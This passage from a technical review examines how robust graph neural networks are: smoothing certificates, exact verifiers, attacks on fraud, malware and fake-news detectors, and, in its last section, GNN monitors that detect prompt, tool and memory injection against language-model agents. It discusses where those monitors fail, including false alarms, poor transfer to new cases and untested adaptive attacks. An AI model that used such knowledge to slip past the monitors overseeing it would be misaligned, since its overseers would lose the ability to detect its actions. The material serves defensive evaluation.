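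Earlier schemes for discrete data used the same probability for additions and deletions, which doesn't work on sparse graphs. In Cora-ML, where the average node has about six neighbours, a probability of 0.01 would add about 28 random edges per node. Separate probabilities let the defender add edges rarely (p₊) and delete them often (p₋). The noise is still heavy. With p₊ = 0.001 and p₋ = 0.4, an average node in Cora-ML keeps about 3.4 of its 5.7 edges and gains about 2.8 random ones. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore train the GNN on noisy graphs too.

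### Certifying one deletion, then three

Suppose a smoothed classifier with these two probabilities chooses between classes A and B, and predicts A. The attacker deletes one edge. The noise affects every other pair of nodes in the same way before and after the attack, so only the deleted edge matters.

| Noisy copy | Probability, original graph | Probability, attacked graph |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the edge | 0.6 | 0.001 |
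| Lacks the edge | 0.4 | 0.999 |

Copies without the edge are 0.999/0.4 = 2.4975 times as likely after the attack. In the worst case, all the votes for B come from such copies, and B's share grows from 1 − p by this whole factor. The prediction stays at A if

2.4975 · (1 − p) < 0.5

so 1 − p must be below 0.2002, and p must be above 0.7998, or about 0.80.

With three deletions, the worst case is that all the votes for B come from copies that lack all three edges. Such copies have probability 0.4³ = 0.064 before the attack and 0.999³ = 0.997 after it, which is a factor of 15.58. B's original share must therefore be below 0.5/15.58 = 0.0321, and p must be above 0.9679, or about 0.97. For r deletions the condition is

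p > 1 − ½ · ( p₋ / (1 − p₊) )^r

Additions are much harder to certify. An edge missing from the graph appears in a copy with probability 0.001. If the attacker adds that edge, the probability rises to 0.6, so B's share can grow 600-fold. The table gives the p needed to certify against each attack.

| Attack | Required p |
|---|---|
| One deletion | 0.7998 |
| Two deletions | 0.9198 |
| Three deletions | 0.9679 |
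| Five deletions | 0.9949 |
| One addition | 0.99917 |
| Two additions | 0.99942 |
| Three additions | 0.999998 |

The defender can only estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so Bojchevski and colleagues classify a million of them. Their certificates hold with 99% confidence. If 970,000 of the million copies are classified as A, p is almost certainly above 0.969, which is high enough to certify the label against three deletions. With only 1,000 copies, the same share shows that p is above about 0.955, which is too low. Even if all million copies are classified as A, the lower bound on p is 0.999995, which with this noise certifies the label against 12 deletions but only two additions.

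The smoothed toy classifier withstands more changes than its certificate guarantees. Nearly all the votes that class A loses come from copies where the noise deletes both neighbours with feature 1, keeps the neighbour with feature −1 and adds another −1 node. This happens in about 0.03% of copies, so p is 0.9997, which is enough to certify two additions but not three. But A still gets 59% of the votes after an attacker adds three −1 nodes. The smallest successful attack takes four flips, for example those three additions and the deletion of a neighbour with feature 1. The certificate covers only two additions because it uses only p, and three additions could change the prediction of some other classifier with the same p.

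Bojchevski and colleagues tested three kinds of GNN on Cora-ML and PubMed. They concluded that none was really robust, especially to changes in the edges. Edge additions were the hardest changes to certify. The graph attention network did best of the three when the attacker changed features, but worst when the attacker changed edges.

Bojchevski and colleagues certified many more nodes against deletions when they set p₊ to 0. This setting hardly changes the required p (0.8 instead of 0.7998 for one deletion), so the gain probably arises because the GNN classifies the copies more consistently when they contain no random edges. However, the defender can't certify any additions with this setting. Bojchevski and colleagues argue that certifying deletions is often what matters. If an attacker has already added up to three false edges to the graph, the clean graph is at most three deletions away,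 so a certificate for three deletions shows that the node would get the same label in the clean graph.

### Exact verification on small budgets

Smoothing can fail to certify a prediction that is robust, whereas exact verification always gives the right answer if it finishes. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents GNNev, which turns the network, the budget and the possible flips into equations and inequalities. A solver then searches for a permitted graph on which another class scores at least as high as the predicted one. Any such graph is an attack, and the prediction is robust if none exists.

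The solver works faster if it is given the range of values that each part of the network can take. For a mean over neighbours, GNNev splits the budget into deletions and additions in every possible way. It finds the lowest mean for each split by removing the largest values and adding the smallest. In the toy classifier with a budget of two, the splits are two additions, one of each, and two deletions. The lowest mean is 0 in all three cases, so three calculations instead of 36 trials show that the label stays at A.

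In a network with several layers, these ranges are often too wide to determine whether a prediction is robust. GNNev first gives the solver only the last layer, with the ranges of its inputs. If this looser problem has no solution, the prediction is robust. Otherwise, GNNev adds the previous layer and runs the solver again. Starting with the last layer helps with node classification because each earlier layer adds many more neighbours. The number of variables can grow with the square of the number of nodes within reach of the target, so the size of the neighbourhood matters more than the size of the whole graph.

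Liu and colleagues tested GNNev on three-layer networks, allowing five minutes per prediction on one processor core. For networks that sum over neighbours and a budget of two deletions, GNNev settled every case on Cora within 40 seconds and every case on Citeseer within two minutes. But this was a comparison with an older tool, and GNNev only had to check that the predicted class beat one particular other class. When it had to check all other classes, it slowed down at budgets of five or more for networks that take the maximum over neighbours. GNNev also handles additions, but the tests allowed only a few randomly chosen new edges per node. Its proofs cover only those edges, whereas a real attacker could choose any new neighbour.

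*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) introduces RobLight, another exact verifier, which handles deletions and additions with budgets of up to five flips. On whole-graph classification, it works with networks of up to four layers, while the other tools in the comparison ran out of time on the deeper ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that RobLight outperforms GNNev, but it can't verify changes to features and doesn't produce a proof that others can check.

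Other recent work keeps the edges fixed. In *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026) verify networks that predict the state of electric power grids with 24, 39 and 118 buses (connection points), and also use two collections of protein graphs. Their tool, GNNV, takes a range of possible measurements at the nodes and along the edges and computes a set containing every output the network could give. The set can be too large, so GNNV fails to prove that some robust predictions are robust.

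The proof may also cover a narrower range of measurements than the stated one. Tumlin and colleagues describe using a single variable for each feature, shared by all the nodes. If the proof does this, it covers an error that raises the voltage readings at all buses together, but not one that raises the reading at one bus and lowers it at another.

### Attacks on certificates and prediction sets

An attacker can make a certificate less useful without making it false. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used EvA, their genetic algorithm, to reduce the share of nodes that a smoothed classifier can certify. On Cora-ML, they used the noise from the example above and certificates against three deletions, so EvA searched for attacks that would push as many nodes as possible below p = 0.968. To save time, EvA reuses the noisy copies of the original graph for every candidate attack and redraws the noise only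 for the node pairs that the candidate flips.

Certified accuracy is the share of nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified. With an attack budget of 5% of the edges that touch the attacked nodes, it fell below the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. The smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy stayed the same, so a check on labelled test nodes would not have revealed the attack.

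In the example, if p is 0.98, B has 2% of the votes, and one deletion can increase this to 2% × 2.4975, or about 5%, which lowers p to about 0.95. The prediction is still A, but it no longer has a certificate against three deletions. It still has a certificate against two, because the attacker has already used one of the three.

The theorem guarantees the same smoothed label only for graphs that differ from the certified one by at most three deletions. EvA found no exception to this guarantee. A 5% budget is roughly 80 flips for the 281 test papers and includes additions, so most of the attacked graphs are far outside the guarantee. A certificate computed on an attacked graph is valid for that graph, but it doesn't show that the prediction is correct or that the graph is the original one.

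Conformal prediction offers another kind of guarantee. It outputs a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The defender needs some labelled nodes that the model hasn't trained on. If there are 99, the defender ranks the model's scores for their correct classes and takes the tenth lowest as a threshold. For a new node, the set contains every class that scores at least as high as the threshold. If the new node and the 99 others are interchangeable, the score of its correct class is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the set omits that class 10% of the time.

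Akhondzadeh and colleagues used EvA to change edges so that the scores of the attacked nodes differed from those of the nodes used to set the threshold. The share of sets that contained the true label fell quickly as the budget grew, and more slowly for an adversarially trained model. This doesn't contradict the theorem either, because the attack breaks the assumption that nodes are interchangeable. In another version, EvA made the sets larger. A set containing all seven classes of Cora always includes the right one, so the guarantee holds, but the set is useless.

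### When the true label changes too

Attacks and certificates both usually assume that the correct label stays the same when the graph changes. Dai and colleagues made this an explicit condition in 2018. An attack on node c in graph G counts only if the changed graph G′ is equivalent to G for the purposes of the task, and they define equivalence in two ways. If a perfect classifier f* is available, the condition is

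f*(G′, c) = f*(G, c)

A classifier known to give the true label can check whether a changed graph keeps its label. This worked for the task of counting connected components, because a simple program can find the true count. When no such classifier exists, the fallback is to limit the number of edge flips and the distance between the nodes involved. These limits are easy to check, but meeting them doesn't establish that the label is still right.

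Limits on each node's degree have the same purpose, since a large change at one node may alter what the graph means. If degrees can grow by at most half, as in some of EvA's tests, the toy target's degree can grow by only one. This rules out connecting it to all three −1 nodes but allows the other nine successful sets of three flips, which also delete edges. Limiting the number of changes at a node to half of its edges would allow only one flip at the target and rule out all ten sets, though neither limit depends on what the label means.

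Whether flipping an edge changes the correct label depends on the task. A fraudster who adds respectable contacts is still a fraudster, and a genetics paper that cites neural network papers is still about genetics. In these cases the edges are only evidence for the label, but a molecule's bonds partly determine its label, and deleting one produces a different molecule. GNNev found that one flip was enough to make a network misidentify the property it was trained to detect in 12.7% of cases on MUTAG, a collection of molecules. But Liu and colleagues note that such flips easily produce structures that aren't valid molecules, which have no correct label. Their test on Amazon accounts is easier to interpret, because changing the length of a username is unlikely to make an honest account fraudulent. Changing only that length, within a range of 1 to 10, made the network misclassify 29.1% of the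 accounts.

*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, another 2023 paper by Gosch and colleagues, found that some models are over-robust, meaning they keep the same prediction after a change to the graph alters the true label.

Suppose a graph is generated with two classes of equal size, A and B, and each node links to members of its own class with probability 0.02 and to members of the other class with probability 0.005. With no other information, the best guess for a node is the class that most of its neighbours belong to. A node with two neighbours in A and none in B probably belongs to A. If it gains three neighbours in B, B becomes the better answer, and a classifier that still answers A is over-robust. An attack search would count this as a success for the classifier, because its prediction didn't change.

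A certificate can therefore prove that a classifier makes a mistake. If the smoothed prediction for this node is certified against three additions, the classifier is certain to predict A on the graph where B is more likely. The right certified budget depends on the node. Three additions may barely change the evidence for a node with 40 neighbours in A, but they are enough to reverse it for a node with two.

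The assumption that a changed graph keeps its label is weakest when the attacker can change any number of edges. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (Liang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error rate over a whole population of graphs rather than certifying single predictions, and assumes an attacker who can replace the adjacency matrix with any other. If the task were to count connected components, a classifier that always kept its original answer would be wrong on most of the resulting graphs.

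Large deletion budgets raise a different concern, because they can allow all of a paper's links to be removed. The limit of 12 deletions in the smoothing example is more than twice the degree of an average paper in Cora-ML, so a certificate of that size means the smoothed classifier would classify such a paper the same way without any links. That is reasonable if the paper's words are enough to identify its topic. But a network that ignores edges gets such a certificate for every paper, at any budget, including the papers it misclassifies.

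## Testing detectors of fraud, malware and false news, 2018 to 2026

In 2018, Dai and colleagues attacked a GCN that separated normal from abnormal transactions in a network of buyers, sellers and credit cards, built from one day of trading on an e-commerce site. Deleting the most damaging edge near each target lowered the GCN's accuracy by 3.5 points. A real fraudster probably couldn't have done this, because the edges come from the site's own records, which outsiders can't delete. The fraudster could only have traded differently, for instance by using another card, and that would have changed other edges too.

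### What the edges stand for

| Detector | Nodes | Edges | What an attacker can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Accounts, cards, reviews or insurance claims | Transactions, or something two reviews or claims have in common | New accounts, and what the attacker's own accounts do next |
| Malware | Functions in a program | Calls from one function to another | Almost anything, provided the program still works |
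| False news | Users and posts, or news articles | A user shares a post, or the same users share two articles | What the attacker's own accounts post and share |

Fraud detectors usually label single nodes, while a malware detector labels a whole graph that represents one program. Bilot, El Madhoun and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Malware Detection with Graph Representation Learning*, describe several such graphs. A function call graph shows which functions call which, and a control flow graph shows the paths execution can take. Software can build these graphs by reading the program's code or by running the program. Reading the code is faster and covers every branch, while running the program can miss branches but works better on disguised code. Ideally the graph would capture what the program does, stay the same when its author disguises the code, and not depend on the programming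 language. Bilot and colleagues consider it hard to achieve all three at once.

A malware author controls every node and edge of the program's graph, whereas an account holder can't edit the links between other users. But the malware must still run and do its damage, and removing a call may break it, so most tests only let the attacker add to the graph.

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions for changing a real object in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019). The attacker must be able to make the change, the object must still do what it did before, it must look genuine to a human analyst, and the change must survive any automatic clean-up before classification. Limiting how many edges an attacker can add or remove does not ensure that a change meets any of these conditions.

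These conditions can matter a lot. In the toy classifier, nine of the ten successful sets of three flips delete an edge to a neighbour. If the neighbours created those edges, for example by following the target's account, the attacker can't delete them, so only one set remains.

A single real action can also change many edges. In YelpChi, a graph of online reviews, an edge joins two reviews if the same user wrote both, or if they cover the same product and share a star rating or a month. Someone who reviews a product that already has 30 reviews that month adds at least 30 edges and can't add only some of them. A budget of three edge flips would rule out this easy action but allow combinations of edges that no review could produce.

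### Fraud gangs that add their own nodes

*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2024) avoids the problem of deleted records by letting the attacker only add nodes. It simulates a gang that tries to hide a group of fraudulent nodes by adding new reviews, claims or articles around them. Choi and colleagues call it the first study of attacks on GNN-based fraud detectors. Dai and colleagues had attacked a general-purpose GCN, whereas Choi and colleagues also tested three networks designed for fraud detection. Two of these, CARE-GNN and PC-GNN, select which neighbours to use, because fraudsters often connect to honest users as camouflage. The third, GAGA, combines neighbours in groups based on their distance from the node and any known labels.

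The attack, MonTi, uses a neural network to choose the features and edges of all the new nodes together. It sends no queries to the detector, but it needs the whole original graph, some of the labels and a surrogate model. A gang might get the graph from a public review site, but would be unlikely to have an insurer's records of other people's claims.

The table gives the share of the gangs' fraudulent nodes that each detector missed before and after the attack, which used an ordinary GCN as the surrogate.

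| Data | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 29.8% → 55.6% | 59.1% → 94.2% | 28.0% → 29.6% |
| Insurance claims | 16.4% → 18.6% | 16.2% → 19.8% | 15.7% → 27.3% |
| News articles | 48.0% → 88.4% | 55.6% → 89.4% | 21.7% → 41.3% |

On the insurance data, which came from a real but anonymous company, the specialised detectors resisted attack fairly well, but general-purpose networks did not. When attacker and defender used the same type of model, a GCN's miss rate on this data rose from 27.7% to 99.5%. GAGA was also almost unaffected on the reviews, although it missed 37.7% when MonTi used another GAGA as the surrogate.

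The attackers had generous budgets. In the insurance tests, the average gang had between five and six claims to hide and a budget of about 19 new claims with 130 edges. For reviews, the averages were about five reviews to hide, 25 new ones and 2,120 edges. Filing 19 more claims takes documents and perhaps a cooperative doctor, and each claim gives the insurer another chance to notice the gang. The test counts only the original fraudulent nodes, so it doesn't show whether the detector flagged the new ones.

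MonTi also selects each edge separately and sets the new nodes' features directly. For reviews and articles, it keeps each feature value within the range found in the original graph, but this doesn't guarantee that a real review or article could have that combination of values. The results therefore apply to an attacker who can edit the graph directly, and one who had to write the reviews might achieve less.

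### False news and the accounts that share it

In the news data, GossipCop-S, the nodes are articles, and an edge means that several Twitter users shared both articles. Choi and colleagues mostly kept only the strongest 5% of these edges. Adding an edge in practice would therefore require several accounts to share both articles, and the edge would have to be strong enough to be kept. The average budget was 52 new articles with 2,356 edges, or about 45 edges per article. Choi and colleagues did not count the accounts or shares needed to create them.

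The attack raised CARE-GNN's miss rate much more for large gangs than for small ones, but large gangs also had bigger budgets, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of budget. Choi and colleagues measured a gang's size by counting its articles and all their direct neighbours. For gangs of at most ten, the miss rate rose from 48.0% to 58.7%, and for gangs of more than 1,000 it rose from 55.0% to 98.7%. Under the published formula, which bases the budget on the same count, the smallest gangs could add one article and the largest at least 50.

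The number of new articles may also matter more than where they attach. When Choi and colleagues connected the new articles at random, CARE-GNN still missed 79.6% of the fake articles, compared with 88.8% under the full attack in the same experiment.

Changing edges in a graph of users and posts is closer to what an attacker does, because one edge can stand for one share. In *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023) test detectors by manipulating the engagement around a news item. *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information* (2025) presents a framework for coordinated attacks by several attackers on a graph of users and posts, and describes the robustness of graph-based detectors as largely under-researched. An attacker can add shares from controlled accounts but can't remove those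 of honest users, and so may be unable to change most of the edges around a false story that has spread widely.

### Mal2GCN and non-negative weights

Malware authors can add as much harmless-looking code as they like. In *MAL2GCN*, Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili (2022) designed a detector of Windows malware that ignores such additions. It represents a program as a call graph, in which each node is a function whose features count how often it uses each of 500 system functions and 500 pieces of text. A two-layer GCN processes the graph, the readout averages the representations of all the functions, and a small network turns the average into a probability that the program is malware.

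To see the problem with an ordinary detector, suppose it computes

score = 3 · (suspicious calls) − 1 · (ordinary calls)

Suppose a malware detector gives each suspicious call in a program a weight of 3 and each ordinary call a weight of −1. A program with two suspicious calls and one ordinary call scores 5. If its author adds six ordinary calls, the score drops to −1 and the program looks harmless. Mal2GCN's robust version sets every negative weight to zero after each round of training. In this example, ordinary calls would then have a weight of 0, and the program would score 6 however many its author added.

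The counts can't be negative, and the ReLU keeps the values inside the network non-negative. A sum with non-negative weights never falls when one of its inputs grows, so each layer's outputs are at least as high as before. Adding system calls or text to a function can therefore never lower the malware probability.

Kargarnovin and colleagues trained and tested their detectors on 58,157 programs, slightly more than half of them malware. To test robustness, they made 2,000 altered versions of one malicious program by inserting harmless-looking code that never runs. The attack didn't use the detector's parameters or outputs.

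| Version | Accuracy | Malware detected | Altered versions detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.44% | 97.16% | 40.05% |
| Trained on altered versions | 98.15% | 97.76% | 75.20% |
| Non-negative weights | 96.41% | 95.12% | 100% |

The defence lowers accuracy by only about one point, but it raises the share of malware missed from 2.8% to 4.9%. Both parts of the network need non-negative weights. When only the final classifier had them, the detector caught 8.55% of the altered versions, far fewer than the ordinary detector.

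The 100% result is weaker evidence than 2,000 samples would normally provide, because they all come from the same program, a tool for disguising other malware. If the detector recognises the original and the changes only add to existing functions, the proof already implies that it will recognise every altered version. The test provides little evidence of how well the detector would recognise other malware families.

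### Additions the proof leaves out

The proof assumes a fixed call graph, which matters because the readout is an average. Suppose a program has four functions, and one entry of their representations is 8 for one function and 0 for the others. The average is 2. If the program's author adds four functions whose entry is 0, the average drops to 1, even though no weight is negative. The GCN layers have a similar weakness, since they divide each message by √(d(u) · d(v)), and an extra call increases d. Non-negative weights therefore protect against additions inside existing functions, but not necessarily against new functions or new calls between functions.

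*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) gives the general rule that a detector is robust if the attacker can only increase its features and its score never falls when the features increase. The paper notes that histograms typically fail the first condition, and averages fail it too. A GNN could meet both conditions by summing messages and function representations instead of averaging them. Kargarnovin and colleagues considered a sum and a maximum for the readout, but the average did best when they tuned the model.

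Attackers who hide or remove evidence pose a different problem. Kargarnovin and colleagues acknowledge that Mal2GCN, because it reads a program without running it, is vulnerable to malware that compresses its code, encrypts its text or loads functions only at run time. They suggest running the program in an emulator for a limited number of instructions and building the graph from that. In tests on PDF files reported in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), detectors whose scores can't fall did best against insertions, but networks trained against both insertions and deletions were more robust when the attacker could make any change.

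### How much the restriction costs

A detector with non-negative weights can't use evidence that a program is harmless. This limitation reduced Mal2GCN's performance only slightly, but it had a much larger effect in a harder test in *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026). The paper studied detectors that represent an Android app as a set of features, such as the permissions it requests, rather than as a graph. The detectors trained on apps from 2021 and classified apps that appeared up to the end of 2024, with monthly updates. Only about a tenth of the apps were malware.

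Herzog and colleagues measured performance by F1, which combines the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are correct. Requiring all weights to be non-negative lowered the F1 of an established neural network from 37.5% to 13.1%. Their own detector, MalSets, requires non-negative weights only in its last step. Before that, it computes a representation of each feature and keeps the largest value in every position, so adding features can't lower any of these values. Its F1 was 38.4%, compared with 48.1% without the restriction.

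The attacker could add up to 100 code fragments from harmless apps. With full knowledge of the model, this got 96.5% of the detected malware past the unrestricted version and none past MalSets. (Herzog and colleagues calculated the fragments' effects from earlier measurements instead of rebuilding every app.)

The unrestricted detector recovered much of this loss when the attacked apps entered its monthly updates, for which analysts label 400 apps. The share of otherwise detectable malware that got past it fell to 24.5%, and its F1 was 36.7%, close to MalSets' 38.4%. Its F1 fell to 30.3% when the attacker also tried to make the detector confident in its wrong answer, so that analysts would be less likely to check the app. MalSets therefore makes most sense for an operator who expects frequent attacks or can't retrain often. When attacks are rare, its F1 is nearly ten points lower than the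 unrestricted detector's.

### Measuring missed detections

Academic benchmarks usually report accuracy, which can be misleading when fraud is rare. Only 1,264 of the 122,792 insurance claims were fraudulent, so a detector that approved every claim would be 99% accurate. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed fraud from false alarms, so the 3.5-point drop on Dai and colleagues' transaction data could be due to either or both.

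A more useful test is to set the detector's threshold so that a fixed share of honest cases raises an alarm, then compare the share of fraud missed before and after the attack. Even at a 1% false-alarm rate, the insurer would have to investigate 1,215 honest claims. If the detector caught 80% of the fraud at that rate, fewer than half of its alarms would be correct.

Holding the false-alarm rate constant also makes defences easier to compare. Mal2GCN's published accuracy, precision and recall imply false-alarm rates of about 2.2% for the ordinary version and 1.8% for the defended version, which has non-negative weights. The defended version misses more malware partly because it raises fewer alarms, so the gap in missed malware would probably be smaller if both versions had the same false-alarm rate.

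An attack's success rate isn't enough either, because it usually counts only the cases the detector caught before the attack. Suppose one detector misses 50% of fraud and an attacker gets 10% of the rest past it, while another misses 10% and the attacker gets 40% of the rest past it. The attack success rate is lower for the first detector, but under attack it misses 55% of all fraud and the second misses only 46%. Herzog and colleagues' network with an F1 of 13.1% is an extreme case, since no attack on it succeeded. Choi and colleagues report total misses but no false-alarm rate.

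### Counting what an attack costs

An edge budget treats every change as equally hard to make. For a detector in use, counting accounts opened, claims filed or money spent would make more sense. Kargarnovin and colleagues at least measured how much code the attacker had to add. Adding less than 50% more lines got every altered program past a detector that reads raw bytes, while getting every one past ordinary Mal2GCN took more than 500%. Code is easy to generate, though, so this difference may matter less to a malware author than the cost of 19 false claims would to a fraud gang.

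Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers should count how many of an attack's queries the detector flags as bad, because flagged queries can lead a service to slow down or suspend the account. They found that existing label-only attacks trigger many flags, and designed versions that trigger between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer, though some of these need many more queries in total. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender.

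An attacker who starts from detected malware triggers an alarm with every query until one version evades detection. This is a serious obstacle for a label-only search on graphs, which took about 1,600 to 1,800 queries per graph in Mu and colleagues' tests. A test could therefore report how many attacks succeed before the tenth alarm, or before the service blocks the account. Such a limit does not stop an attacker who can run a copy of the detector privately, or who prepares the attack on a surrogate model, as MonTi does.

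### Detectors in use

Dai and colleagues, Choi and colleagues, and Kargarnovin and colleagues all trained the detectors they attacked, so their results don't show how a company's system would respond. The 2026 survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* finds that the architectures that top public leaderboards are seldom deployed. Herzog and colleagues mention one test of a deployed system, though it didn't involve graphs. In that test, Liang and colleagues added features typical of harmless pages to phishing pages and got them past the classifier that Google's Chrome browser used at the time.

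## Testing graph classifiers that monitor language-model agents, 2025 to 2026

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a task and carry it out with tools such as a web browser or an email account. Several agents can work together by exchanging messages. An attacker who gets false instructions into one agent's prompt, memory or tool outputs may make that agent act against its user and mislead the others. Researchers have trained GNNs to detect such attacks, using graphs that represent either a group of agents or the steps of a single agent's run.

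### From a conversation to a graph

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents each agent as a node, with a directed edge to every agent that receives its messages. A text encoder turns everything an agent has written so far into a list of numbers, which serves as the node's features, and does the same for the messages along each edge. After each round of conversation, a GNN gives every agent a probability of being compromised. G-Safeguard then cuts the outgoing edges of the agents it flags, so the other agents no longer receive their messages.

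*GRAD* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2026) classifies a whole graph that represents one agent's run. Each node is an operation, such as retrieving a web page, saving a summary to memory or calling a tool. Its features include the operation's text, its permissions and its position in the run. Typed edges join consecutive operations, as well as operations up to five places apart that may be related, such as a write to memory and a later read. Fixed rules infer these relations from the order, type and wording of the operations, so the edges are guesses about how information flowed.

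The graph is meant to help when no single step looks suspicious. For example, an agent may leak a confidential report by finding the file, opening it, summarising it and sending a message, all of which are ordinary actions.

### How well G-Safeguard stops an attack from spreading

Wang and colleagues trained their GNN on conversations between agents running on GPT-4o-mini. They turned some agents into attackers by instructing them to argue for a wrong answer, hiding malicious instructions in a tool's output, or putting false information in their memory. They then tested the GNN on groups of agents running on five different models, all from 2024.

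The table gives the share of agents that behaved maliciously or answered wrongly after three rounds, without and with G-Safeguard. The agents were connected at random, and the prompt attacks used common-sense questions.

| Agents' model | Prompt attack | Tool attack | Memory attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.2% → 29.4% | 26.2% → 3.3% | 14.6% → 11.1% |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% → 21.6% | 3.3% → 4.2% | 16.4% → 11.7% |
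| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.6% → 36.8% | 65.0% → 53.3% | 44.7% → 17.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 41.1% → 27.2% | 17.5% → 24.2% | 41.5% → 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% → 32.2% | 50.0% → 26.7% | 31.3% → 12.1% |

In the prompt attacks, between 20% and 29% of the agents were already malicious or wrong before they exchanged any messages. G-Safeguard mostly kept the share of such agents near that level. It also worked on groups larger than the eight-agent groups it had trained on, lowering the share from 50.8% to 11.5% with 65 agents.

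The detector made things worse for Claude 3.5 Haiku under the tool attack in all four arrangements of agents that Wang and colleagues tested. One possible reason is that it cut off honest agents who would have corrected the others, but the published results don't include the false-alarm rate needed to check this. They give only a "recognition accuracy", which was above 80% when the agents played different roles. If that figure counts every agent, and two out of eight agents are attackers, a detector that never raised an alarm would score 75%.

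### Who counts as a false alarm

Later papers show why false alarms are hard to count in a group of agents. A worked example in *PropGuard* (2026) has three attackers and five honest agents. The GNN gives the attackers a risk score of about 1 throughout. The honest agents start at 0, but two rounds later their scores have risen to between 0.62 and 0.93 because the attackers have influenced them. Flagging one of these honest agents is a false alarm if the aim is to find the source, but not if the aim is to stop harmful messages.

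Some tests fix in advance how many agents the classifier will flag. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) always labels the three highest-scoring agents as attackers, for a fair comparison with earlier work. In a group with no attackers, this rule would flag three honest agents.

Cutting off an agent can hurt task completion even when the alarm is correct, because the agent may have had a job that no other agent can do. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), which proposes a rival method that corrects agents instead of removing them, reports an average task-completion rate of 0.83 with G-Safeguard and 0.78 with *BlindGuard* (2025), a later GNN-based defence. *SAIGuard* (2026) argues that most defences react only after an agent has produced harmful output, and simulates how a message would spread before letting it through. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the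 same limitation in G-Safeguard, since some agents are already compromised by the time it finds an attacker.

### GRAD's detections and false alarms

Song and colleagues report false alarms in full. They measure detection with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless run, so random guessing scores 50%. They trained and tested GRAD on three datasets adapted from existing benchmarks.

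| Dataset | Attack | AUROC | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomp | A harmful goal split into innocent-looking requests | 97.2% | 95.4% | 13.8% |
| MCP | Malicious content in tools | 77.6% | 52.0% | 14.1% |
| MRT | Harmful tool use over several turns | 86.6% | 83.3% | 58.0% |

The false-alarm rate on MRT is so high because the alarm threshold didn't work as well on new runs. It had flagged only 0.4% of harmless runs in the data used to choose it. On MCP, a text-only version of GRAD did slightly better than the full version, with an AUROC of 79.9%. The graph helped most on Decomp, where the text-only version reached 86.8%.

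A monitor is most useful if it detects an attack before the harm is done. When Song and colleagues showed GRAD each Decomp attack only up to the proposed harmful action, it detected 89.7% of the attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 8.0%. A language model that read the same history detected every attack but also flagged 37.9% of the harmless runs. In a separate test with live agents, the language model took about 600 milliseconds per check, while GRAD took about 8, not counting the time to build the graph.

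Decomp's test set has three attacks for every harmless run. If only one run in 100 were an attack, about one alarm in ten would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

In the most informative test, reported in an appendix, Song and colleagues froze their trained detectors and had a language model write 60 new tasks with harmless counterparts. They discarded 13 tasks that failed validity checks before scoring the rest. The table compares GRAD with a detector that reads the steps in order without a graph, and with one that uses only the text.

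| Detector | AUROC, original cases | AUROC, new cases |
|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| Steps in order | 91.7% | 67.5% |
| Text only | 86.4% | 58.3% |

At a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, GRAD detected 85.6% of the original attacks with 7.5% false alarms. On the new cases, it detected 43.5% with 34.0% false alarms and no longer outperformed the detector without a graph. The new cases were not designed to fool GRAD, but they were generated text rather than records of real runs, which may explain part of the drop.

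Song and colleagues let GRAD block actions by live agents in simulated tool environments. A version trained only on Decomp also performed poorly there, with an AUROC of 68.6%, so they retrained it on runs from this setting as well. The table shows the results for 20 attacked and 20 harmless runs with each agent model.

| Agent's model | Successful attacks, without → with GRAD | Harmless tasks completed, without → with GRAD |
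|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 35% → 0% | 100% → 75% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 30% → 10% | 90% → 40% |

With GLM-5.3-Flash, GRAD prevented four attacks on balance, while the number of completed harmless tasks fell by ten.

### Recognising an attack and withstanding one

All these results concern attacks on the agents. Neither G-Safeguard nor GRAD has been tested against an adversary who knows about the detector and adapts the attack to it. Wang and colleagues gave their attackers fixed instructions that didn't mention a detector, and Song and colleagues used fixed attacks from benchmarks.

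Song and colleagues define an attack in terms of an adversary who chooses the attack most likely to succeed while GRAD is running. That would be an adaptive attack, but they tested GRAD against fixed attacks. Earlier GNN defences did much worse under adaptive attacks, so GRAD's good results against fixed ones are weak evidence that it is robust.

*Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (2025) does include a test of this kind, in which the attackers had details of the whole system, including how the defence scores agents. The monitor still identified the malicious agents in 81% to 82% of cases on average. This was lower than its usual accuracy, but the accuracy of the group's final answers fell only slightly. The result doesn't carry over to G-Safeguard or GRAD, which work differently.

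### When the framework fixes the edges

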